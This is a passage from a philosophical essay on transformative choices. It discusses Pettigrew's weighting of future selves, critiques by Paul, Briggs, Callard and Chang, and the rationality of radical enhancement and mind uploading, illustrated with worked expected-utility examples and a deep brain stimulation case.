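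Weights could also depend on how close each self is to the present one. According to Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, the published book draws on Parfit's account of identity and gives more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories and values. This keeps people from abandoning their values as soon as other values would be easier to satisfy.

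Pettigrew himself noted in a post for the OUPblog that the charge of parochialism then returns, because a person may never choose anything that would change her very much. Whether this happens depends on how steeply the weights fall as the change gets larger. If the enhancement would change Mira so much that her later self gets only 1/3 of the weight, accepting is the better choice if that self would value the new life at more than 12. She can still choose a large change, but the greater the change, the more she would have to gain from it.

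Burri objects that weighting by closeness gives the wrong answer when the later values are better. In the published version of Fernando's case, he wants his pension to go to charity but knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. If he weights by closeness, he should bind himself to the donation. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same weighting, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally superior.

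Pettigrew's theory allows this, since rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. Burri sees that as a limit on its usefulness. Almost any choice could come out best under some weights, and the considerations that might favour one set over another are too many and varied for the theory to list. But she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

If Mira chose the weights herself, she would have to use some set of values to do it. Her present values would give her a reason to choose weights that favour declining. If she used a weighted average instead, the result would depend on the weights she started with. A starting weight of 0.4 on her present self favours accepting, and so favours keeping that weight low, while a starting weight of 0.6 favours declining and keeping it high. Either weight would be justified by its own standard, much as Mira would be glad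 of whichever choice she made.

Choosing *w* therefore looks like choosing an end. It settles how far Mira should aim to satisfy her later self's wishes for their own sake, and no fact about the enhancement can settle that for her. Pettigrew could answer that the weights are partly a matter of duty. He thinks Mira owes her future selves some consideration because her decision affects them, whether or not she cares about them. That would make *w* more than a preference, but it would also take the theory beyond advice about means. He accepts that such duties permit a wide range of weights, so Mira would still have to choose among them.

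### Paul's objections and Briggs's alternative

Paul reviewed the book for *The Philosophical Review* in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of her two main objections was that Pettigrew assumes we can compare utilities across selves. The encyclopedia notes that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are difficult.

Her other objection is that his theory treats a person's future selves like other people. Mira wants to know how to live her own life. It seems wrong for her to consult her later self as she might consult a colleague, because her relation to that self is what makes the choice hard.

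Pettigrew had already accepted much of this description. In his post for Open for Debate, he says that he should think of himself as a collective rather than a single unified person, and he finds precedents in Hume and in some interpretations of Buddhism. But the members of a collective needn't be strangers. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) compares a person's selves to artisans who each build one part of a clock, making separate decisions in the service of a shared project.

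The averaging rule can treat Mira as one person, since it requires only that she values the same life differently at different times, which nobody disputes. Paul's objection has more force against the reasons Pettigrew gives for the weights. He appeals to gratitude for sacrifices and to duties to those affected by a decision. These ideas come from relations between people, and it isn't obvious that they apply within one life.

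The philosopher R. A. Briggs has a different proposal based on prudence. As the encyclopedia describes it, Briggs favours the preferences a person actually has over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, but doesn't favour her present preferences over her future ones. Bykvist (2006) defends a related view in *Prudence for changing selves*. He considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married and married if she stayed single. He argues that the only feelings that count are those she has about a life while she is leading it.

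This is a plausible reason to leave out the 2 in Mira's table, and Pettigrew's rule leaves it out too. But it doesn't settle her choice, because which preferences are actual depends on what she does. If she declines, she never has the enhanced preferences, and every preference she has favours the life she leads. If she accepts, she has both sets, and her earlier preference for staying as she is goes unsatisfied. A rule that only avoided frustrating actual preferences would therefore always favour staying the same. To avoid that, the rule has to take account of how strong the preferences are, which means comparing the 9 with the 6.

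Pettigrew recognises that the disagreement is about comparing utilities. He cites Briggs for the claim that they can't be compared even between selves of one person, and he tries to answer it by matching changes in value to known differences. If this method fails, both his rule and Bykvist's fail.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve doubts that any measure of welfare based on preferences can avoid serious drawbacks, because it will either neglect a person's present interest in what she comes to want or judge her later life by values that may be alien to her. He suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different ideas of a good life recognise as valuable. If both of Mira's selves value health and close friendships, for example, she could compare the two lives on those goods without putting her 9 and her 6 on one scale. She would still need to decide how much each good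 matters, and her two selves may disagree about that too.

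## Choosing by discovery, aspiration, commitment or small steps

Pettigrew and his critics disagree about how to combine Mira's present and later values, but they all want some estimate of how good the enhanced life would be. Other philosophers have looked for ways to choose without such an estimate. Mira might choose out of curiosity, or because she half understands a value and wants to understand it better. She might make a commitment that itself gives her a reason, or try the new life a little at a time.

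### Wanting to find out

Paul's own solution is to base the choice on whether one wants to make the discovery. Someone who can't know what parenthood would be like may still know whether she wants to find out, and to learn who she would become. She can rationally have a child for the sake of that discovery, or remain childless if she would rather not find out. Either way, she relies on a preference she already has, and Paul thinks this preference can guide her regardless of whether the new life would be good or bad.

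In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) considers someone who hears from experts that she would be happier as a vampire. Paul thinks this person can turn down the happier life to remain who she is, even if the experts are right. Paul uses the same reasoning to defend people who don't want children against the charge that they fail to see what is best for them.

Choosing by discovery works well for the traveller in Thailand, who risks only an unpleasant mouthful of durian, but less well when the stakes are high. Suppose Mira values the discovery itself at 2. Since she values staying as she is at 6, she should accept only if the rest of the enhanced life would be worth more than 4 to her, and Paul holds that she can't know whether it would be. To choose by discovery alone, she would have to want to find out what the enhanced life is like however bad it might be, and few people are that curious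 about an irreversible change.

Chang thinks the new question misdescribes the choice, because deciding whether to have a child is mainly deciding whether to bring someone into the world. She finds it odd to treat this as a choice about having an experience, and odder still to treat it as a choice about learning what the experience is like.

*Choosing to be changed* makes a related objection on behalf of the other people involved. If an expectant mother said she became pregnant to discover what being a parent was like, we would want to hear another reason, such as wanting to love and care for a child. A husband who asked his wife why she married him would hardly be satisfied with "to find out what it would be like". The paper accepts curiosity as a basis for some choices, such as a woman's choice to become a soldier only to learn what battle is like. It also acknowledges that Paul lets people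 weigh other reasons alongside discovery, but argues that discovery should usually count for little.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could call this a moral objection, which would apply just as well to having a child out of self-interest. That is a fair defence of the claim that choosing by discovery is rational. But a parent's utilities can reflect how much she cares about her child's life, so expected utility can take the child into account in a way that a wish to discover her own new life does not.

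Curiosity also gives little help to someone choosing between two unknown lives. Ullmann-Margalit's gifted young person, who could become a concert pianist or a physicist, would discover a new life either way. On Paul's view, she chooses to discover one kind of life over the other. But if she prefers to discover the pianist's life because she loves playing, she is really choosing it for her love of playing.

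Arvan, in *How to Rationally Approach Life's Transformative Experiences*, recommends preparing for the unknown instead of trying to evaluate it. He argues that if Paul is right, people should become more resilient, so that they can cope with whatever happens and don't expect life to go according to plan. This is sensible, but resilience would help Mira whether she accepted or declined, so the advice doesn't help her choose. Arvan suggests that future research could connect resilience to particular choices, for example by showing that raising children tends to make people more resilient. Even then, becoming more resilient would be a strange reason to marry someone, as *Choosing to be changed* points out.

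### Reaching for a value one only half understands

The philosopher Agnes Callard also objects that a wish for discovery gives no reason to prefer one new life to another. Her 2018 book *Aspiration* describes people who work to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class.

At first, the student gets little out of classical music. But she has caught glimpses of something valuable in it, and she thinks the fault lies in her rather than the music. She enrols in the class, where she has to work to stay awake and may need other incentives to keep going, such as a good grade. As she learns what to listen for, the music starts to hold her attention and she needs the incentives less. Eventually she listens to it for its own sake and sees much more clearly what she was after when she enrolled.

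A classmate who only wants an easy credit might attend all the same lectures, but he would be satisfied with the credit even if he never came to like the music. The aspiring student would drop an incentive if it stopped helping her learn to appreciate the music.

Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls the student's reason "proleptic" because it anticipates a value that she can't yet fully appreciate. She can rationally act on her present idea of the music's value even though she knows it is inadequate. She must already glimpse that value and be dissatisfied with how little of it she can see, but she doesn't need to know how much she will value the music later. This can also help the young person choosing between the piano and physics, since she may have glimpsed more value in one of them.

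A Humean could reply that the student wants to become someone who appreciates music, and that the class is a means to this end. Callard argues that no familiar kind of reason can replace a proleptic one. Wanting a good grade, for example, wouldn't explain why the student kept listening after the exam, and if she already loved the music, she wouldn't need the class. Wolfson's (2024) *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a long critique of Callard's book, questions both proleptic reasons and the idea of partly grasping a value. Having enjoyed a few pieces and expecting to enjoy more, or trusting a friend who loves classical music, might explain why the student takes the class, but neither explains why she thinks she is failing to hear something that is already there.

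A glimpse can also mislead. Someone drawn to a cult by the warmth of its members could go through the same stages as the music student. She might find obedience hard at first, work at it, and eventually value it for its own sake, but her effort wouldn't make that value worth having.

Callard's account is most convincing when the change is gradual, and she thinks more changes are gradual than people suppose. *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that she rejects the idea of a single decision after which the change unfolds by itself. Another review, Thomason's *Aspiration*, summarises Callard's account of becoming a parent. People imagine having children, try to learn about it, and, with parenthood in mind, pay attention to the children they meet. By the time they decide to have children, they are already partway through a longer change.

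This describes many parents well, but not the man in Ullmann-Margalit's footnote who feared becoming boring. He acquired the values of his friends who had children without trying to.

It doesn't fit Mira's enhancement well either. She could spend months talking to enhanced people and begin to see what they value. But the procedure would change her values all at once, whether or not it gave her the ones she had been trying to acquire. If the music student notices after three weeks that she is only learning to show off, she can change how she listens or leave the class. Mira could make similar adjustments while preparing, but not after the procedure, which is irreversible.

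### Making a reason by committing

In 1999, an operation partially restored the sight of Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years. By then he had broken several downhill skiing records and invented a GPS system for blind people. Chang suggests that life with sight and life without it offered him very different goods that may have been on a par, meaning that neither life was better but they weren't equal either. She thinks that when options are on a par, it is a mistake to keep looking for a fact that would make one better.

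Chang's solution is that a person can then create a reason by making a commitment. She distinguishes "given" reasons, which don't depend on the person's will, from "will-based" reasons, which do. May had a given reason to have the operation, because sight might bring him closer to his wife and children. If he had committed himself to that closeness, putting his whole self behind it, he would have created an additional, will-based reason. He could then have had most reason to have the operation.

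On this account, the commitment would have changed May before the operation, from someone for whom the two lives were on a par to someone with most reason to choose sight. Chang calls this a change in his "normative character", roughly the sort of person he is as shown by the reasons he has made his own. The operation also changed his reasons, for example by giving him a reason to visit museums and weakening his reasons to read Braille. Commitments can change people in small ways too. Someone who commits to a beach holiday over a mountain retreat that was on a par with it becomes, to that small extent, a beach person.

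People can also choose without committing, for example by picking an option arbitrarily or having children because all their friends are doing so. The results may still transform them, but Chang would say that they haven't transformed themselves.

One objection is that this makes reasons too easy to create. If choosing something creates a reason for it, someone could gain a reason to jump off a cliff just by choosing to jump. Jerry Cohen raised a similar objection to Korsgaard's view that the will is a source of reasons, arguing that on that view a mafioso could give himself a reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps.

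Chang answers that given reasons come first. If they favour one option, a commitment can't change what the person has most reason to do. Someone who would become suicidal if she had a child, for example, can't make having one the right choice by committing to it. Will-based reasons can settle a choice only when the given reasons don't.

This deals with the cliff and kneecaps cases, but when options are on a par, reasons are still easy to create. May could equally have committed himself to the life he had built without sight, and he would then have had most reason to refuse the operation. Before he committed, he had no better reason to commit one way than the other. Chang can accept this, since she thinks it is what leaves the choice up to him. Her account explains how someone can stand behind such a choice in a way he couldn't if he had tossed a coin, but it doesn't help someone who is still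 wondering which way to commit.

Mira may not be able to use this method. If her present preferences should settle the choice, her reasons haven't run out and she should decline. Her options could be on a par if neither set of preferences has authority over the other. She therefore needs a view about which preferences count before she can know whether a commitment could make a difference.

### Reasons from who one already is

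Many people already have commitments when they face a transformative choice. *Choosing to be changed* argues that these commitments can give them reasons to act even if they don't know what the new life would be like. In its example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. Her practical identity consists of her values, preferences, commitments and social roles. She values being a doctor and helping people in need, so she has good reason to go, whatever the work would be like for her. Similarly, a good friend will miss a football match to comfort someone whose mother has died, without comparing how the two evenings would feel.

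Julia's values might change in Syria, but the paper argues that this needn't matter to someone who wants her choice to reflect what she values now. This position is very close to the present-preference rule and has the same weakness. If the callous heir considers keeping the estate central to who he is, he can make sure the peasants never get it and still act with complete integrity.

The paper also appeals to moral duties, which help here because they can count against an option without depending on what the chooser values. Suppose one of Mira's friends is ill and relies on her promise of care. The third clinic's enhancement would end Mira's concern for her friends, so her promise gives her a reason to refuse it. That reason wouldn't disappear if she accepted the enhancement and stopped caring.

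Duties and practical identity can still leave the choice open. Someone who values both family life and travelling alone may have good reasons for and against having a child. *Choosing to be changed* allows her to use her curiosity or resilience as a tie-breaker. If her reasons were on a par, Chang would say she could commit to one of the two lives.

### Taking small steps

Ullmann-Margalit suggests that people can sometimes avoid a big decision by taking small steps. Someone for whom marriage would be a big decision could live with her partner first. An academic who is offered a post in a country she has never visited could go for a term, then for a year with her family, and only then decide whether to move. By that time, the decision may no longer seem like a big one. The method requires a choice that can be split into reversible steps, so it doesn't work for becoming a vampire or having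 a child.

When a trial is possible, it can be very valuable. Suppose a clinic offers Mira a temporary version of the enhancement. In an earlier example, a 3/4 chance that she would value the enhanced life at 9 and a 1/4 chance that she would value it at 1 made accepting worth 7, against 6 for staying as she is. If the trial would tell her which value was correct, she could keep the enhancement if it was worth 9 and go back if it was worth 1:

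3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 6 = 8.25

The trial is worth having if it lowers her utility by less than 8.25 − 7 = 1.25 units. It would help even more if the worse possibility were −7. She should then decline if she couldn't have a trial, but with one she could still expect 8.25, minus the utility lost to the trial, because she wouldn't have to keep a life she valued at −7.

This calculation assumes that the trial would only give Mira information. A trial of a transformative experience might also change what she wants. Like Ullmann-Margalit, Paul thinks that some choices only seem reversible. If Mira likes the enhanced life at the end of the trial, she may be judging it by values that the trial gave her.

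A series of small steps could therefore take her somewhere she didn't want to go. Suppose the clinic divides the enhancement into three stages and lets her reverse each one:

| Mira's preferences | No enhancement | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| After stage one | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| After stage two | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| After stage three | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

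At the start, Mira prefers stage one to no enhancement, by 7 to 6. After stage one, she prefers stage two to staying there, again by 7 to 6. After stage two, she prefers stage three, by 8 to 6. She could go back at any point but never wants to, because she always prefers the stage she has reached to the earlier ones. She ends up with the full enhancement, which by her original preferences was worth only 3, compared with 6 for no enhancement. Each comparison uses a single row of the table, so the result doesn't depend on putting her different preferences on a common scale.

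Mira's path looks a lot like what Ullmann-Margalit called drifting, in which a person makes a series of modest decisions and only later sees how much they mattered. Unlike a drifter, Mira knows from the start that the whole change would be big. But knowing this doesn't protect her if she judges each step only by what she wants when she takes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether each small step could be rational when the whole leap would not be. Under the present-preference rule, Mira should refuse to go straight to stage three, yet each step looks right if she considers only its immediate result. If she could foresee the whole table, she would realise that stage one would lead her to stage three, and she should refuse even stage one unless she could make sure of stopping there. But someone with that foresight would have much less need for a trial.

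Mira could decide in advance to stop after stage one and ask a friend to hold her to it, as Parfit's young Russian asked his wife to do. This would protect her original preferences, but it would also prevent her from learning that they were mistaken. If the music student had made a similar arrangement to leave the class once she began to prefer string quartets to pop songs, she would have left just as she was starting to hear what she had been missing. Mira's later preferences deserve as much trust as the student's only if the stages have helped her understand the enhanced life, and haven't merely made her like it.

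## Enhancement and uploading as transformative choices

Mira's enhancement is invented, but philosophers have asked the same questions about enhancements that people hope to develop. Transhumanists want humans to use technology to go far beyond their present limits, and they usually argue that this would be rational. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, use Paul's work to argue that for some enhancements a rational choice may be impossible. They rely on three premises:

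1. A choice is rational only if the chooser considers enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience before having it.
3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.

A "rational" choice here is one that serves the chooser's own values. An enhancement that nobody could rationally choose in this sense might still be good for society.

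### The missing information

To support the first premise, Lyreskog and McKeown describe a game show contestant who wants to win as much money as possible and must choose one of two closed boxes. One is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, and the other is purple, shiny and loud. These facts don't help her choose, so it can't be true that she should choose one box over the other. If the host then tells her that purple boxes always contain the larger prize, she knows enough to choose the purple one.

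The example doesn't quite support the premise. Before the host speaks, the contestant has no reason to prefer either box, but it isn't irrational for her to take one, just as it isn't irrational to pick a candy from a bowl of identical ones. The host's tip that the purple box is worth more then gives her enough reason to choose it, even though she still doesn't know what is inside. The visitor to the Mystery Closet was in the same position.

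Lyreskog and McKeown say that the second premise is true by definition. But if an experience counts as transformative only when nobody can get enough information about it beforehand, the third premise becomes harder to establish. One would have to show that an enhanced life would be new, that it would change what a person wants, and that she could not learn from any evidence how much she would value it.

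Their own example of space travel suggests that such evidence can exist. Many astronauts who see the Earth from space report a profound change in outlook (the overview effect) and a new sense of connection to humanity and nature. Buzz Aldrin came back from the Moon with no sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years. Lyreskog and McKeown accept that these reports reduce uncertainty, but argue that they can't convey what the experience is like. Even if so, a trainee astronaut can still use the reports to estimate her chances of a good or bad outcome, which is all that expected utility requires.

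The argument is most convincing for people who have no such reports, such as the first astronauts or the first person to have an IQ of 500. Lyreskog and McKeown also discuss a moral enhancement that would make people care about strangers as much as they care about those close to them. To suggest the size of such a change, they quote a person diagnosed with psychopathy, who said that most people feel an emotion at seven or eight on a dial of ten, while psychopaths feel it at zero to two. Moving from ordinary to radically enhanced empathy might be as big a change as moving from two to eight.

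The third premise is plausible for enhancements like these, and Lyreskog and McKeown don't apply it to most others. They also allow that someone could rationally choose a transformative enhancement to explore new states of mind, or to join a group whose members already have it. They find few such reasons in the writing of transhumanists, who mostly promise better lives.

In a footnote, they suggest that declining may be rational even when accepting is not, because the chooser already knows her present life and values. Paul disagrees, since both choices rest on the same comparison. The game show example supports Paul, because a contestant who learns that the orange box contains exactly £100 still doesn't know whether it is the better box.

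Lyreskog and McKeown don't want to prohibit these enhancements. They point out that people are free to become parents or fly to the Moon, and they see no reason to treat enhancement differently unless it would cause other serious harm. They would prefer to give people more help with the decision, as family planning groups do for prospective parents.

### Growing up or being taken over

The philosopher Nicholas Agar is more worried about changed values than about missing information. *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (Agar and McDonald, 2017) defines a transformative change as one that significantly alters what a person values. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), Agar accepts some moderate enhancements, which keep people within or close to the present human range, but rejects radical ones that would take them far beyond it, such as a thousand-year lifespan or the ability to run a marathon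 in fifteen minutes.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Truly Human Enhancement* describes the book's main illustration, the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Aliens take over sleeping people, who keep their memories but acquire the aliens' values and lose the capacity for love and ambition. The victims think their lives are much better and try to convert everyone else. Viewers don't take the victims' enthusiasm as a reason to join them.

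The reviewer replies that people have often seen a change in values as an alien takeover. This may be how Romans saw early Christianity and how American segregationists saw the civil rights movement. The segregationists were wrong, so horror among people who hold the old values doesn't show that a change would be bad. The present-preference rule has the same weakness in the case of the callous heir.

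Agar accepts that his conclusion depends on the chooser's values. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, a reply to the philosopher John Danaher, Agar (2014) writes that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that his own values make it imprudent for him to become either. Much of what he cares about, such as Jane Austen's fiction and his closest relationships, depends on human-level capacities. He doesn't think a gradual change would be better, since people have good reason to prevent dementia however slowly it develops.

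In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) also starts from people's present values but reaches the opposite conclusion. He defines a posthuman as someone with at least one central capacity far beyond what any current human can reach without new technology. The central capacities are staying healthy, thinking, and responding emotionally to life and other people. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them.

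Bostrom's case rests on wishes that people already have. They pay for medical care because they want to stay healthy, and many would like to understand more or enjoy life more fully. Posthuman capacities would give them more of these things. He imagines someone who at first can concentrate better and hear more in music, and who at 170 is inventing new art forms and still helping friends in trouble.

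People's present wishes aren't always clear. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. If answers about an ordinary long life vary this much with the question, answers about radical enhancement are probably no steadier.

Bostrom also considers a theory on which something is valuable for a person if she would value it were she perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with it. He doesn't claim that this proves his conclusion. Applying the theory to Mira may only restate the problem, because the perfectly acquainted Mira might be the enhanced Mira, who values the enhanced life at 9.

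Bostrom and Agar both compare enhancement to growing up. Adults have far greater capacities than infants and remember almost nothing of infancy, but nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. Bostrom argues that if humans normally matured into posthumans, we would think it a misfortune to remain human. Agar replies that the adult's judgement has authority over the child because children want and expect to grow up. He concludes that an adult who doesn't expect to become posthuman can reject the judgement of a posthuman self.

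This seems to give the child's wishes too much weight. If an eight-year-old decided never to grow up, we would still think her adult self was a better judge of whether she should marry or join the army. Adults have authority over such questions because they understand them better. If so, Bostrom needs to show that posthumans would understand what matters in human life better than humans do, and greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that.

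Bostrom and Agar may disagree less about values than about what enhancement would do. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for someone whose deepest commitments rule it out, such as a man devoted to a wife who strongly wants him to remain human. He thinks a person's identity is safest if the change is gradual and freely chosen at each step, adds capacities without removing old ones, and preserves her memories, relationships and many of her basic desires. The body snatchers fail these conditions, and so does the third clinic's enhancement, which would end Mira's concern for her friends. Agar suspects that radical enhancement would often have effects like that. He points out that most parents would be as horrified to learn that they would soon stop caring about their children as to learn that they would be unable to protect them.

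### Betting on an upload

Uploading would move a person's mind from the brain to a computer, which nobody can do yet. It raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the person would survive, whether the upload would be conscious, and whether its values would still be hers.

Whether a person survives uploading depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If a person is a living organism, uploading kills her, even if the upload is conscious and remembers her life. If continuity of memories and character is what makes her the same person, she might survive.

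On the second question, people who hold biological views of consciousness are sceptical about conscious computers, while those who hold functional views are more sympathetic. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both camps overestimate what the evidence shows and that nobody is yet justified in taking either side. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) also concludes that no definitive answer is currently possible, because researchers don't agree on the minimum conditions for consciousness.

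In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) uses this uncertainty to argue against uploading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to upload and become vastly more intelligent. The philosopher John Searle denies that computers can think. He imagines sitting in a room and following an English rulebook for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. To people outside, he seems to understand Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thinks a computer likewise handles symbols without understanding them. If he is right, anyone who uploads and has her brain destroyed dies and is replaced by a machine with no conscious thoughts.

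Agar calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's. A person who thinks there is an 80% chance that Kurzweil is right should still refuse to upload, because a 20% chance of death is too high a price. Suppose Mira, already healthy and long-lived thanks to biological enhancements, values continuing that life at 8, being a conscious upload at 9 and death at 0:

| Option | Kurzweil is right (0.8) | Searle is right (0.2) | Expected utility |
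|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her brain | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Upload and destroy it | 9 | 0 | 7.2 |

She should refuse. More generally, if *p* is her credence that Kurzweil is right, uploading has the higher expected utility only if:

*p* > (value of keeping her brain − value of death) / (value of a successful upload − value of death)

With these numbers, *p* would have to be above 8/9. But if she valued a successful upload at 12, *p* would only have to be above 2/3, and she should upload at 80%. If she had a terminal illness and valued her remaining life at 1, uploading would clearly be the better choice. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for a dying person. But he expects medicine to greatly extend life before anyone works out how to upload, so most people who face the choice will have a lot to lose.

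The wager therefore depends on the assumption that the gain from uploading is fairly small. Agar compares a one-in-ten chance of $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but he thinks most people would prefer the first, because $1 million already buys much of what they want. Similarly, biological enhancements would satisfy most of the desires people now have, and few of those desires require an uploaded mind.

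Levy (2011) replies that a rule against actions that might cause death can't guide anyone, because it would exclude too many ordinary actions. He also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes. A summary of the debate published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes a further objection. People who already have long lives and enhanced minds might still care a great deal about what only uploading could add, just as a multimillionaire to whom an extra million means little might still be tempted by a much larger prize. According to Levy, Agar judges the benefits of uploading from the point of view of people today and the risks from the point of view of these future people, who have much more life to lose.

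This is a good objection, because the utilities in the table have to belong to the person choosing. If enhancement has already changed what Mira wants, we can't take the 8 from her future preferences and the 9 from her present ones.

Danaher follows the debate further in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). Agar conceded that the probability of death matters, not just the possibility. But he argued that people should take seriously the views of opponents who have the same evidence and no ulterior motive, so nobody should be too confident that Searle is wrong. He imagined an omniscient being who offers you a bet, paying a small sum if your philosophical convictions are true and killing you if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't take that bet.

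Danaher objects that this only restates the wager. It also makes refusing look easier than it should, since the being offers very little money and uploading might bring large benefits. McClelland's agnosticism is a problem for both sides. If the evidence doesn't justify a view about conscious machines, it is hard to see what justifies a credence of 80%, or any other figure precise enough to compare with 2/3.

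The table also treats the first two questions as one. Suppose Mira thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the upload would be conscious, and only a 0.7 chance that a conscious upload would be her. Her credence that she would survive as a conscious upload is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Even at a value of 12, uploading scores only 0.56 × 12 = 6.72, so she should refuse. This calculation assumes that a conscious upload who isn't Mira is worth no more to her than death, though she might value leaving such a successor behind.

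The third question affects the 12 itself. Kurzweil imagines uploads absorbing more and more of the universe's matter into their own minds. Agar replies that such a being might have little individuality left and values quite alien to ours. If Mira would survive but stop caring about everyone she now loves, she might consider that outcome worse than death. Uploading then wouldn't be a good choice by her present preferences, even if she were certain that she would survive and be conscious.

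Sato and Ota (2024) argue in *マインド・アップローディングを選ぶことは合理的か* ("Is it rational to choose mind uploading?") that choosing to upload can still be rational even if the experience is bound to be transformative. Their view fits Pettigrew's reply to Paul, though good evidence about the value of an uploaded life would be hard to find.

### How these choices differ from parenthood

Prospective parents can learn from millions of people who already have children, some delighted and some not, and can look for those who resemble them. The first users of a radical enhancement would have nobody to ask. People considering uploading might have many uploads to ask, but Agar points out that the uploads' answers would be weak evidence that they were conscious. An upload would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because it would perform the machine equivalent of introspection and report the result.

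Replacing the brain bit by bit might not help either. Agar imagines surgeons replacing the part of someone's brain that does arithmetic with an implant, then asking her whether multiplying 5 by 5 feels any different. The answer, 25, would come to mind as before, whether the implant was thinking or merely calculating. If Searle is right, a person could lose more and more of her mind this way without noticing, because she would still perform every task as well as ever.

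Unlike having a child, an enhancement might be reversible, but someone whose values it had changed might not want to reverse it. Uploading that destroys the brain is irreversible, although the upload could presumably be switched off.

Copying has no parallel in parenthood. A clinic could make an upload and leave Mira's brain intact, so she wouldn't risk death. But she would keep her body and carry on with her old life, while the upload lived a different life. For her, the choice would be more like creating another person than like being changed by becoming a parent. The copy might still show how the change affects someone like her. Agar warns that copying has its own dangers, because uploads whose powers kept growing might soon stop treating ordinary humans as equals.

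Parents also can't decide in advance what they will come to want. The designers of an enhancement might be able to let Mira choose her later preferences from a menu. That would remove much of her uncertainty, and it would also make her later approval one of the effects she chose.

### Contentment to order

In the extreme case, a clinic can make anyone content with any life. Mira could accept the enhancement, join the police or spend her days counting blades of grass, and the clinic would make her glad of it afterwards.

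Her gladness would then tell her nothing about whether she had chosen well. Approval is evidence for a choice only to the extent that it is more likely after a good choice than after a bad one. Suppose Mira starts with a credence of 0.5 that the enhanced life is good by some standard she trusts. She thinks that people approve of it afterwards with a probability of 0.9 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. When she hears that a person like her approves, her credence that it is good should become:

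(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75

If the clinic guarantees approval, both probabilities are 1, and the same calculation gives 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, which is the probability she started with. Hearing from more satisfied customers, even a thousand, wouldn't change it.

This limits what we can conclude from the Mystery Closet. If the closet works by changing what people value, a visitor should expect unanimous praise even if something terrible happens inside, just as the body snatchers are unanimous.

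Someone who cares only about contentment might answer that approval doesn't need to be evidence of anything. But then the clinic gives her no reason to choose one life over another, because she could stay as she is, ask for the contentment alone and do equally well. The satisfaction-at-the-time rule has the same result, since the clinic could make any life score as high as any other.

Ordinary choices have some of this problem too. Most parents become attached to whatever child they have, so their gladness about having had the child is weaker evidence of a good choice than it seems, though it is still some evidence because parents' satisfaction varies with how their lives go. The more reliably a technology produces approval, the more people deciding whether to use it have to rely on other evidence, such as whether enhanced people keep their friends or can explain what they have learned.

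### A patient who could be asked in either state

The nearest existing case involves deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and some other disorders. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received the treatment for advanced Parkinson's disease three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts.

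When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. The doctors found no setting that controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

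The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent to decide. He chose the stimulation and the mania, and was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

His judgement was sound when they asked him, and he chose a state in which he would lose it. His choice therefore didn't depend on later approval. This matters because a manic patient might well have approved of being manic because of the mania itself. He had also lived in both states so, unlike the people in Paul's examples, he had some idea of what each was like, although his memory of the mania may have been unreliable.

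The doctors couldn't simply follow his present preferences, because adjusting the device could change them. They needed another reason to favor his preferences in one state over those in the other, and they relied on his mental competence. Leentjens and colleagues point out that the accepted views on competence did not account for treatments that could themselves affect it. Competence wouldn't settle Mira's choice, since she would be competent both before and after the enhancement.

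The case doesn't show that the man preferred his manic personality. He may have accepted the mania in order to be able to move. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he might have felt more authentic when stimulated, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) calls this reading speculative because it rests on her interpretation rather than on anything the patient said.

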